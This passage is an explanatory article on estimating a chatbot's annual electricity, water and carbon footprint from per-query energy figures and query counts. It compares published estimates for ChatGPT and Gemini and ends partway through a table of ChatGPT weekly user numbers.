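# Projecting a Chatbot's Annual Electricity, Water and Carbon Use from Per-Query Estimates

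## What an annual projection calculates

An annual projection of a chatbot's footprint is an estimate of the electricity and water that a service such as ChatGPT uses in a year of answering users, and of the greenhouse gas emissions from that electricity. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, does not publish these totals, so journalists and researchers multiply the energy of a single query by the number of queries in a year, then convert the resulting electricity into litres of water and tonnes of carbon dioxide. A query is one user message and the chatbot's answer, though many sources call it a "prompt", "message" or "request". Most projections leave out training, the long computation that produces a model before anyone can use it.

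### What happens when a chatbot answers

A message typed into ChatGPT travels over the internet to a data centre, a building full of servers. Software splits the text into tokens, the units a language model processes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, then run the tokens through the billions of numbers that make up the model. They process the whole message first, then produce the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model, so a long answer uses more electricity than a short one. The chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove the heat also use electricity.

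The energy one query uses is the time the answer takes multiplied by the query's share of the server's power draw. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates energy this way for 30 models. It assumes that a large model runs on a server with eight GPUs and a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts, and that the server handles eight users' queries at once. One eighth of that server's maximum power for one second comes to about 0.35 watt-hours. Real answers take longer than a second and servers draw less than their maximum, but this estimate is the right order of magnitude for a short exchange.

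### Energy, power and their units

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is the total amount of electricity it uses over a period. A 10-watt lamp uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in one hour and 20 Wh in two.

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh, a megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh, a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 MWh and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1,000 GWh. Based on the household figures in Jegham and colleagues, an average US home uses just under 11 MWh a year. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, cite an estimate that training GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, used 7,200 MWh, or 7.2 GWh. The world's data centres together used about 415 TWh in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

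Average power is annual energy divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. A service that uses 8.76 GWh a year draws one megawatt (MW) on average, and one that uses 8.76 TWh draws one gigawatt (GW).

### Why outsiders multiply

The operator of a chatbot could in principle get its annual electricity use from its own systems, but few operators share such figures. OpenAI does not disclose its annual emissions (Kron, 2026, *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they make public, lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that disclose none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) found that, among 754 notable AI models, direct disclosure of energy or emissions peaked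 in 2022, when 10% of that year's models came with some figure. They also found that in May 2025, 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many different models, went through models with no environmental disclosure.

Providers withhold this data partly for commercial reasons. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting method for companies that buy AI services, points out that the most useful numbers are also the ones providers want to protect: how many queries share a machine, how busy the hardware is, and how much the latest software has saved. Some providers also do not separate AI computing from their general cloud business, and Jegham and colleagues found that cloud companies' environmental reports combine all workloads. Secrecy may work against the providers, since tests outside real production can overstate the energy of a query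 by 4 to 20 times, according to research cited in the accounting method.

In November 2026, OpenAI pledged to publish the water and power use of its US data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. For one project in Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI has committed to a yearly report that covers water and energy. Both commitments concern whole sites. A single data centre can train new models, serve ChatGPT and handle requests from other companies' software, so a site's total does not isolate the chatbot's use.

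People still want product totals. Journalists quote them to give readers a sense of scale, but of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that Luccioni and colleagues checked, 75 repeated energy figures either without mentioning uncertainty or without giving a source. Companies need estimates for their own emissions reports that will withstand an audit. Regulators need to decide which services should have to report. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes quarterly disclosure for any service above 10 million queries a day, and ChatGPT handles about 250 times that number. Grid planners work in units of power, and Bahi (2026) provides a conversion in *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates. If a billion people each use 24 Wh per day, the constant draw is one gigawatt. Researchers use totals to see how much of AI's electricity use chat explains. In *How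 much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie describes an IEA calculation in which the whole world sends 10 billion text queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each. The total is 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what used the rest.

### The formula

In words: for each day of the year, take the number of queries, split it among the models that answer them, multiply each part by the energy that one query takes on that model, and add everything up. In symbols:

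$$E = \sum_{d=1}^{365} \sum_{m} Q_d \cdot s_{m,d} \cdot e_m$$

Here $Q_d$ is the number of queries on day $d$, $s_{m,d}$ is the fraction of those queries that model $m$ answers (its model share), and $e_m$ is the per-query energy of model $m$.

The sum over models matters because energy use per query varies widely between models. Bahi's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 4.7 Wh for an answer from a reasoning model, which generates long intermediate working before it replies. If one query in ten goes to the reasoning model, the average rises from 0.34 Wh to 0.78 Wh, and the annual total more than doubles.

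The per-query figure has to cover the building as well as the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Microsoft reports a PUE of 1.12 for its Azure cloud, which Jegham and colleagues take as the host of OpenAI's models, so every 100 Wh used by the computers requires another 12 Wh for cooling, power conversion and lighting. An analyst must multiply $e_m$ by the PUE unless $e_m$ already covers the whole building, in which case multiplying would count this extra electricity twice.

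Water follows from electricity, by two routes. On-site water evaporates in the cooling systems of the data centre. Off-site water evaporates at the power plants that supply it. Each has a factor in litres per kWh, $w_{\text{on}}$ and $w_{\text{off}}$:

$$W = \frac{E}{\text{PUE}} \cdot w_{\text{on}} + E \cdot w_{\text{off}}$$

The formula divides by PUE because the on-site factor refers to the electricity that reaches the computers. Some studies, such as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which examines the resources used to develop language models, add the two factors together and multiply once. This makes little difference when PUE is close to 1 and the on-site factor is small. The formula gives consumption, the water that evaporates, rather than withdrawal, which also includes water returned to the river or the pipe. Rottenberg and colleagues report IEA estimates for all data centres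 in 2023 of about 560 billion litres consumed and about 5,500 billion withdrawn.

Annual carbon emissions are $C = E \cdot c$, where $E$ is annual electricity use in kWh and $c$ is the carbon intensity of that electricity, meaning the greenhouse gas emitted in generating each kWh, in kilograms of CO2-equivalent. A kilogram of CO2-equivalent is the amount of any greenhouse gas that has the same warming effect as one kilogram of carbon dioxide.

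### A worked example

For example, an annual projection could multiply 2.5 billion queries a day, the count OpenAI gave for July 2025, by 0.34 Wh per query, the average its chief executive, Sam Altman, stated in a blog post a month earlier. Because 0.34 Wh is supposed to be an average over all of ChatGPT's queries, the calculation doesn't need each model's share of them. If the daily count is constant, the annual total is the daily total multiplied by 365.

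- 2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 850 million Wh, or 850 MWh a day
- 850 MWh × 365 = 310,250 MWh, or about 310 GWh a year
- 850 MWh ÷ 24 hours = a constant draw of about 35 MW

That is as much electricity as roughly 29,000 US homes use in a year, or about a third of the power of one large data centre. Rottenberg and colleagues give 100 MW as typical for such a centre. They did nearly the same calculation with 0.3 Wh per query and got 750 MWh a day, so ten days of queries use more electricity than training GPT-4 did.

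If the 0.34 Wh covers the whole building, the factors that Jegham and colleagues use for Azure (0.30 litres of water per kWh on site, 3.142 off site, and 0.3528 kg of CO2-equivalent per kWh) convert 310 GWh into about 1.06 billion litres of water and 109,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. More than nine tenths of the water evaporates at power plants. The factors in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, which describe a data centre with closed-loop cooling and no on-site evaporation, give 0.4 billion litres and 103,000 tonnes for the same electricity. The carbon estimate is only slightly lower, but the water estimate falls by more than half, mostly because the second set of factors assumes much less water use per kWh at power plants.

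The example also assumes that ChatGPT's daily queries stay constant all year. OpenAI had reported 1 billion queries a day in December 2024, and a service that grew in a straight line from 1 billion to 2.5 billion over a year would use about 217 GWh at the same 0.34 Wh per query, rather than 310 GWh. A projection for a calendar year therefore needs a growth curve, an assumed path of daily queries from January to December.

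### Which inputs are disclosed, estimated or guessed

OpenAI has disclosed both numbers in the worked example, but without supporting detail. It has given query counts for only a few dates. Its blog post gave 0.34 Wh of energy and 0.3 millilitres of water per query without a method for either. Bahi records the energy figure as one of five, out of 132, that state no boundary (a list of what the number counts), so it may or may not include cooling or the idle machines kept ready for busy hours. Cloud hosts publish PUE and on-site water factors, but only as averages over many buildings.

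Most of the rest is estimation, of varying quality. Anyone who wants the energy use of a particular ChatGPT model must infer it from the speed of its answers and from assumptions about the hardware, as Jegham and colleagues did. Of the 134 published estimates in Bahi's database, 98 come from models of this sort and 22 from direct measurement. Google's measurement paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), found that published figures for one chat prompt vary by an order of magnitude, and attributed the variability of the modelled ones to poorly constrained assumptions. Public agencies publish national and regional averages for carbon intensity and off-site water, but an average for the United States is still a stand-in, because nobody outside the company can tell which data centre, on which grid, handled a given query.

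Model shares, the growth curve and the query mix (how many queries are short, long, or heavy on reasoning) are close to guesswork. In their 2025 projection for GPT-4o, Jegham and colleagues assigned it 700 million of the 1 billion daily queries because it was then ChatGPT's default model and the figure seemed conservative. They assumed that 80% of those queries were short and 20% medium-length, and that the number would grow by 20% a month until May and more slowly after that. They stated these assumptions openly, but quite different values would have been equally justified. Shares are even harder to estimate for later versions of ChatGPT. Rottenberg and colleagues point out that, from GPT-5 on, the system routes each query to a larger or smaller model according to its difficulty, and the user does not see how large a model answered.

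## The energy of one query

Until early 2025, the most commonly quoted figure for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh. Since then, OpenAI, Google and several groups of outside researchers have put an ordinary text query at between 0.2 and 0.6 Wh. These figures agree less well than that range suggests, because they cover different equipment and are based on answers of different lengths. Two of the best known are also for the median query, while a projection needs the average.

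### Google's measurement

Google is the only operator to publish a per-query energy figure with a detailed method. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* reports that the median text query to Gemini, Google's chatbot, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025.

To estimate the energy of one Gemini query, Google's researchers first listed every model involved, including the small ones that sort and route incoming queries and score the answers. They then identified the machines that ran those models and recorded each machine's power draw at its power supply, separating working time from idle time. They multiplied the total by the data centres' PUE, which averages 1.09 at Google, and divided by the number of queries users sent over the same period, always a day or longer.

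The AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh. The ordinary processors and memory that feed those chips used 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for surges and breakdowns used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion used another 0.02 Wh. Google's estimate excludes the internet connection to the data centre, the user's own device, data storage and training.

Benchmark tests usually count only the AI chips and keep them fully loaded. Google recalculated its own figure of 0.24 Wh per query to resemble such a test and got 0.10 Wh. Counting only the chips lowered the figure to 0.14 Wh, and using data only from the most efficient tenth of data centres lowered it to 0.10 Wh. With everything counted, those data centres would still use about 0.17 Wh per query.

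The right correction for a chips-only figure depends on how the chips' energy use was measured. Going by Google's numbers, the factor is about 1.7 for chips measured across a working fleet and 2.4 for chips measured under ideal load. MIT Technology Review doubled the chip energy to allow for everything else, a factor between those two.

Google's figure is the best evidence available on how much energy a real service uses per query, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement because Google published neither the query counts nor the power records. The figure covers only text queries to one product. Its "median" is also an unusual kind of median, which matters a good deal for anyone multiplying it by a number of queries.

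### Inferring energy from the speed of an answer

Outsiders cannot read OpenAI's power supplies, but they can time its answers. Jegham and colleagues took response times from Artificial Analysis, a company that continually tests commercial models, and combined them with the power ratings of the server they assumed was doing the work:

$$e = \left(t_{\text{wait}} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{r}\right) \times \frac{P_{\text{GPU}}\,u_{\text{GPU}} + P_{\text{other}}\,u_{\text{other}}}{3600} \times \text{PUE}$$

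Here $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the delay in seconds before the first token appears, $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $r$ is the speed in tokens per second. $P_{\text{GPU}}$ and $P_{\text{other}}$ are the maximum power, in watts, of the server's GPUs and of everything else in it. Each $u$ is the fraction of the corresponding maximum attributed to one query. Dividing by 3,600 converts watt-seconds to watt-hours.

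For GPT-4o, eight Nvidia H100 GPUs rated at 700 W each account for 5.6 kW of the server's 10.2 kW maximum, leaving 4.6 kW for the rest. Jegham and colleagues assume that the GPUs draw 45% to 60% of their maximum while answering, that the rest of the server draws half of its maximum, and that eight queries share the machine. One query's share is then about 0.65 kW, or 0.73 kW with the PUE of 1.12, so each second of answering uses about 0.2 Wh.

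The study's estimate for a short GPT-4o query, with 100 tokens in and 300 out, is 0.42 Wh for an answer that takes about two seconds. The estimate for a medium query, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, is 1.215 Wh for about six seconds. For a long query, with 10,000 in and 1,500 out, it is 2.875 Wh. Because waiting times and speeds vary, the researchers drew 10,000 combinations of the two for each query size and reported the mean. The standard deviation for the short query is 0.085 Wh.

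That spread covers only the variation the researchers modelled. It doesn't account for the possibility that the assumed hardware is wrong or that more or fewer than eight queries share the server. The calculation also leaves out the electricity idle GPUs use, because nobody outside the company knows how many there are.

### Why batching matters so much

Batching means running many users' queries through the model together. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory to generate each new token, and one reading can serve every query in the batch. A server processing sixteen queries at once therefore draws only a little more power than one processing four.

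Jegham and colleagues tested how much their assumed batch size of eight affects the energy per query. In their model, the GPUs draw 40% to 55% of maximum power with four queries in a batch and 55% to 70% with sixteen. Going from four queries to eight cuts the energy of each by about 45%, and going from eight to sixteen cuts it by a further 43%. At those rates, the short GPT-4o query would use about 0.77 Wh in a batch of four and 0.24 Wh in a batch of sixteen. They consider batches of four to sixteen realistic because most models produce their first token within a second, which is consistent with batches of that size.

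When an operator serves more users at once on a server, each answer takes longer but uses less energy. Outside observers can see only the longer response time, which the formula treats as higher energy use. If the real batch is larger than the assumed eight, the estimate is too high.

GPT-4o mini shows how this can go wrong. It is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4o, yet the study estimates that it uses more energy for a short query, 0.58 Wh. The estimate is high because OpenAI's service ran the model slowly, while Microsoft's Azure ran it 47% faster on average. Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI kept GPT-4o mini on older A100 chips. They may well be right, but running a low-priced model in larger batches would also slow its answers, and would lower the energy per query.

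### Simulating a full server

A group at Microsoft avoided the problem by starting from the output of the whole server. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated the energy of a query from the power of a busy server and the number of tokens it produces each second for all its users together. *Joule*, an energy journal, published the paper in 2026. In its basic form the formula is

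$$e = \frac{\text{PUE}}{3.6} \times \frac{P_{\text{server}} \times n_{\text{out}}}{R}$$

with $P_{\text{server}}$ in kilowatts and $R$ the server's total tokens per second. A server that draws 7.1 kW and produces 2,000 tokens per second, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, uses about 0.36 Wh for a 300-token answer. The batch size never appears, because $R$ already reflects it.

The researchers ran the formula 10,000 times for each model, drawing the uncertain inputs from distributions. Server power centred on 70% of the 10.2 kW maximum, and PUE ranged mostly from 1.05 to 1.40. Answer lengths had a median of 300 tokens, with half of answers between 129 and 618. For $R$ they used Nvidia's published speed tests of open models on fully loaded H100 servers. They pooled the results for three models with more than 200 billion parameters, about the size they consider reasonable for GPT-4o. The median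 query used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

The same speed tests can be used to check the assumptions about GPT-4o. A server that sends 300 tokens to each of eight users in about two seconds produces roughly 1,150 tokens per second. Depending on the test, Nvidia's software produced between 2,050 and 3,660 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, when each query had 500 tokens in and 2,000 out. DeepSeek-R1, a larger open model, reached 1,300 tokens per second on a ten-GPU server. GPT-4o's size is secret, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that a batch of eight leaves a server well below capacity and that 0.42 Wh is more likely too high than too low for a short answer.

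Testing a model on a nearly empty server can greatly overstate the energy it uses per query in normal service. Oviedo and colleagues list two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, both run at the same numerical precision. AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard that sends one query at a time, recorded 1.72 Wh per query. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which loads the machine much as an operator would, recorded 0.04 Wh. The answers may have differed in length, but no plausible difference explains a factor of 43.

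The simulation is itself biased towards efficiency, because Nvidia sells the chips and tunes its own software for the tests, and few real servers stay full around the clock. The authors all work for Microsoft, which sells AI computing. They account for idle time separately, by applying a factor of 1.31 when they add up a day's queries. This factor combines 8% for demand that varies during the day, 10% for the network inside the data centre and 10% for spare machines. The 0.31 Wh estimate excludes all three, whereas Google's 0.24 Wh includes idle machines.

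### Counting operations

It is also possible to estimate the energy without timing anything, by counting the arithmetic a model has to do. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) did this for GPT-4o in February 2025. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and it set out its reasoning step by step:

- A model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it produces. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active ones, so each token takes 200 billion operations.
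- An answer of 500 tokens, about 400 words, takes 100 trillion operations.
- An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at most. At 10% of that rate, the answer occupies one chip for about a second.
- Each chip, with its share of the server and the building, draws up to 1,500 W. Epoch AI assumed 70% of that on average, or 1,050 W.

As a single calculation:

$$\frac{500 \times 2 \times 10^{11}}{0.10 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.0 \text{ s}, \qquad 1.0 \text{ s} \times 1{,}050 \text{ W} \approx 0.29 \text{ Wh}$$

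Epoch AI rounds this to 0.3 Wh. The weakest input is the 10% utilization, since doubling it would halve the answer. Epoch AI supported that figure with market prices. Companies that rent out open models compete hard and probably earn thin margins, so their prices roughly track their costs. Llama 3.1 405B cost about $3.50 per million tokens, enough to rent an H100 for about 1.75 hours at about $2 an hour. Processing those tokens takes roughly 800,000 trillion operations. Companies that host open models usually run them with shorter, 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second, so the price implies that the chips worked at about 6% of their peak rate. If the price included any profit, the chips were busier than that.

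Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for most of the other inputs. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the average answer was about 270 tokens, and at that length the same method gives 0.16 Wh. Epoch AI says other reasonable assumptions could lower the result to about 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. Long inputs also raise the estimate, to 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 tokens of pasted text. This is close to the 2.875 Wh that Jegham and colleagues obtained for a similar query by timing answers.

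The outside estimates differ more per output token than per query. Epoch AI's figure works out to about 0.6 Wh per thousand output tokens, the Microsoft median to about 1 Wh, and Jegham and colleagues' figures for short and medium GPT-4o queries to between 1.2 and 1.4 Wh. The per-query figures of 0.3, 0.31 and 0.42 Wh are close partly because Epoch AI combined a low energy per token with a long answer.

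### What happened to the 3 Wh figure

The 3 Wh estimate comes from Alex de Vries, who published it in *Joule* in 2023. According to Epoch AI, he started from a February 2023 calculation of ChatGPT's computing costs by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. That calculation assumed a model with 175 billion parameters, A100 chips, and queries with 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. De Vries then assumed the servers drew their full rated power, 800 W per chip.

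Few chatbot answers run to 1,500 words. Answer length accounts for a factor of four between this estimate and Epoch AI's, and the smaller number of active parameters accounts for a further factor of nearly two. The H100 also does more work per watt-hour than the A100. Some of the tenfold fall therefore reflects progress in chips and models. But much of it corrects an assumed answer length that was already too high in 2023, so the 3 Wh figure probably never described the average query.

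A measurement seemed to support it. Sasha Luccioni and two co-authors had recorded about 4 Wh per query on BLOOM, an open research model, over 18 days in 2022. That server received few queries and did not batch them, so the result is weak evidence of what a commercial service uses per query.

The popular claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search is based on two old figures, de Vries's 3 Wh for a query and the 0.3 Wh that Google gave for a search in 2009. Oviedo and colleagues found no newer public figure for search and think the 2009 one is probably too high for today.

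### Altman's 0.34 Wh

In a June 2025 blog post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours", about what an efficient light bulb uses in a couple of minutes. This is the only figure from inside OpenAI.

The post gives no method or boundary, and it does not specify which models the average covers or whether it includes images and voice. Scott Logic (2025), a software consultancy, noted that the number looks reassuring without that context. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a real number to compare with the estimates but pointed out how much was missing. OpenAI has disclosed little more elsewhere. Its page for educators, *Environmental Impact of AI*, cites an outside estimate of ChatGPT's energy use, Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh per query.

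Jegham and colleagues treat Altman's figure as confirmation of their method because it is close to their 0.42 Wh. The comparison is loose, since their figure is for a short query and Altman's is the average for all queries. Their annual projection assumes that one query in five is medium-length, which raises their average to 0.58 Wh, about 70% above Altman's.

They cite a second match, with a figure from Mistral, a French AI company. Their method gives about 1.09 grams of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token answer, and Mistral reported 1.14 grams for an answer of that length from its chatbot. The two figures should not match exactly, because Mistral's comes from a life-cycle assessment, while theirs counts only the electricity used in answering.

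Even so, 0.34 Wh is plausible. It falls within the middle half of the Microsoft simulation's results and between the two outside estimates for GPT-4o, 0.3 Wh from Epoch AI for a typical query and 0.42 Wh from Jegham and colleagues for a short one. But it cannot resolve details such as whether a projection should add PUE on top.

### Why a median cannot be multiplied

The total energy of a group of queries equals the number of queries times their mean energy. Using the median instead can give the wrong total, because the median is the middle value and does not depend on how far the others lie from it. Suppose nine queries use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh. Together they use 7.7 Wh, but ten times the median is 3 Wh.

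Chatbot queries behave like this example. Most are short and cheap, and a minority with long answers or heavy models use many times more. Statisticians often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of each value follows the familiar bell curve. If the bell curve has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

The quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the data, are enough to find $\sigma$. On a bell curve they lie 0.6745 standard deviations on either side of the centre, so they are 1.349 apart. The Microsoft simulation gives quartiles of 0.16 and 0.60 Wh around a median of 0.31 Wh:

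$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(0.60/0.16)}{1.349} \approx 0.98, \qquad \text{mean} \approx 0.31 \times e^{0.48} \approx 0.50 \text{ Wh}$$

A lognormal distribution fits the middle of these results well. It predicts a median of $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.60}$, or 0.31 Wh, which matches the median the researchers found.

Their daily total gives a second estimate of the mean. They calculate that a billion ordinary queries take 0.73 GWh, which includes the factor of 1.31 for idle time, networking and spare machines. Without that factor, the total implies a mean of about 0.56 Wh per query. This is somewhat more than the lognormal formula gives, so the most energy-intensive queries probably use even more energy than a lognormal distribution would predict. Multiplying the headline 0.31 Wh by a billion queries would give 0.31 GWh, less than half of their total.

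The correction grows quickly with the spread. The mean is 13% above the median when $\sigma$ is 0.5, 65% above when it is 1, and three times the median when it is 1.5. Long reasoning can use more than ten times as much energy per query as a quick reply, so a service that mixes the two would have a wider spread than this simulation of ordinary chat.

Google's median is the average energy per query of one model, not the middle value of individual queries. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, for each day Google calculates the average energy per query of every model behind Gemini, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and counts queries along that ranking until it reaches the halfway point. The reported figure is the average for the model that answers that middle query.

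If a small model answers 60% of queries at an average of 0.24 Wh and a large one answers the other 40% at an average of 1 Wh, Google's procedure would return 0.24 Wh, while the mean across all queries would be 0.54 Wh. Long answers from the small model would raise Google's figure, but higher energy use by the large model would not.

Google chose the median because a small number of queries, with very long texts or on underused models, distort the mean and vary a lot over time. That is reasonable for describing a typical user's query. But Google gives neither the mean nor the spread between models, so nobody can convert the 0.24 Wh median into the mean needed to calculate total energy use. The ratio from the Microsoft simulation does not apply, because Google's figure already averages over all the queries of one model. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by Gemini's query count would probably give too low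 a total.

Altman's 0.34 Wh is the worst documented of the company figures, but it has the most useful form for a projection. If "average" means the arithmetic mean and covers all queries, 0.34 Wh is the only operator figure that an analyst can multiply directly by the number of queries.

### A 33-fold fall in one year

Per-query energy also changes over time. Google reports that the energy used by its median text query fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which together account for nearly all of the fall.

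The paper lists the causes without measuring each one. Newer Gemini models activate only a small part of their parameters for each query. Google also trains small models to imitate large ones (distillation), and the small models fit more queries into a batch. Its chips use shorter, less precise numbers where this does not harm the answers. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one only has to check them. Software moves models between machines as demand shifts, so fewer chips sit idle.

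Working backwards from 0.24 Wh gives about 8 Wh for the median query in May 2024. That is more than twice de Vries's old estimate and far above anything Epoch AI considered typical for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that month. Part of the fall therefore reflects a poor starting point. The way Google defines its median probably contributed too. When a small model replaces a large one in answering the middle query, the median drops abruptly, even if the large model still answers many queries. Google does not say which model answered the middle query at either date.

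Google's rate of improvement may not apply to ChatGPT. If per-query energy fell 33-fold at a steady rate over a year, it would drop by about a quarter every month, and a figure measured in January would be about three times the actual value by May. Assuming no improvement at OpenAI would therefore overstate the total, but using Google's rate would base the projection on a single company's unusual year.

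Oviedo and colleagues simulated how much further energy per query could fall with techniques already in use or close to it. Better hardware and data centres alone would cut the median from 0.31 Wh to 0.16 Wh, better serving software alone to 0.11 Wh, and better models alone to 0.08 Wh. Because these gains partly overlap, the researchers estimate that all three together would reduce energy by 8 to 20 times, less than the product of the best cases. They add that more efficient queries may lead people to ask for more and longer answers. Epoch AI also thought in early 2025 that energy per query could rise or fall, since users might move to larger models that generate more text.

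### Figures from 2026

The most recent estimate, from Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (updated by Epoch AI in July 2026), is about 0.6 Wh for the answer to a 100-word message on a free chatbot. This is double Epoch AI's figure from the previous year, but it includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model, which the older figure left out. Ostrovsky gives no separate figure for the answer alone, so it is impossible to tell whether answering a query now takes more or less electricity than in 2025. For the same reason, the estimate needs adjusting before it is used in the formula for annual use.

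A search found no per-query energy figures released by operators in 2026. In the 2026 post *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton names OpenAI, Google and Mistral as the companies that had published figures over the previous year, and describes the figures as hard to compare because their measurement boundaries, workloads and units differ. Brainpool AI's 2026 blog post *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference* reports no official or independently measured figure for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8, and says that Anthropic has disclosed nothing. Analysts projecting ChatGPT's 2026 energy use therefore still rely on per-query figures for models from mid-2025.

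The table lists the main published values for one text query.

| Source | Energy per query | Date | Method | Boundary | Mean or median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, as recounted by Epoch AI | 3 Wh | 2023 | Computing cost converted to energy | Servers at full rated power | Single assumed query, 2,000 tokens out |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | February 2025 | Count of operations | Chips, servers and building | Single assumed query, 500 tokens out |
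| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o short | 0.42 Wh | 2025 | Speed of answers × share of server power | Active servers and building, no idle machines | Mean for 300 tokens out |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o medium | 1.215 Wh | 2025 | Same | Same | Mean for 1,000 tokens out |
| Altman, quoted by Willison | 0.34 Wh | June 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | "Average", presumably the mean |
| *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* | 0.24 Wh | May 2025, published August | Measurement in production | Chips, servers, idle machines and building | Median by model |
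| Same, narrow version | 0.10 Wh | May 2025, published August | Measurement in the most efficient tenth of data centres | AI chips only | Median by model |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | September 2025, in *Joule* 2026 | Simulation of full servers | Active servers and building, no idle machines | Median; the mean is 0.50 to 0.56 Wh |
| Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | July 2026 | Estimate | Answering plus a share of model development | Typical 100-word message |

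## Counting queries and projecting their growth

OpenAI last gave a daily query count in mid-2025. Since then it has announced user numbers, which grow at a different rate from queries. A projection for 2026 therefore has to convert users into queries and assume how the count changed between the dates with published figures.

### The disclosed query counts

The best figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists based on the company's own records. ChatGPT's consumer plans received 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025. Both figures are from exact counts, averaged over the seven days ending on 26 June because use varies within the week.

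The daily count grew 5.8-fold between those two months, or 15.8% a month at a steady rate. OpenAI's other released figures fit that path. According to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*, Altman said the volume was about 1 billion prompts a day in December 2024, and it reached 2.5 billion about eight months later. Chatterji and colleagues give 18 billion messages a week for July 2025, which is 2.57 billion a day. The three figures for mid-2025 are within about 5% of one another, while estimates of energy per query differ far more.

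The true rise may be slightly smaller than 5.8-fold. People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, but the researchers had logged-out users' messages only from March 2025 on. If the June 2024 total excludes these messages, part of the measured growth comes from including them later. Logged-out users were a minority over the period, so the effect is probably modest.

OpenAI appears to have published no daily count since. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a running list kept by the marketing company Superlines, still gives 2.5 billion a day as the latest official figure. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages up to September 2026, but its charts show shares of messages and rankings of countries rather than daily totals.

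The closest thing to a newer figure comes from Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products. In a November 2026 interview summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), he said ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google. OpenAI counts a query as search-type if it makes ChatGPT look something up on the web, which excludes plain writing and coding requests. TechRadar puts Google's volume at roughly 5 trillion queries a year, or 14 billion a day, and a fifth of that is about 2.7 billion a day. By this estimate, ChatGPT was handling about as many search-type queries in late 2026 as queries of all kinds in mid-2025. The Google figure is from 2025 and may not be the one Fry used.

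### Weekly users

OpenAI announces user numbers more often. A weekly active user is an account, or a browser for people without an account, that has sent ChatGPT a message in the past seven days. The table below combines the July 2025 count from Chatterji and colleagues with announcements reported by Fortune (2025), Outlook Business, TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) and CTV News. The two latest figures come from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a recap of its developer conference, and from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The growth rates count whole calendar months.

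| Date | Weekly users | Monthly growth since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 300 million | | Outlook Business |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 15% | Fortune |
| March 2025 | over 500 million | 25% | Outlook Business |
| July 2025 | 700 million | 9% | Chatterji and colleagues |
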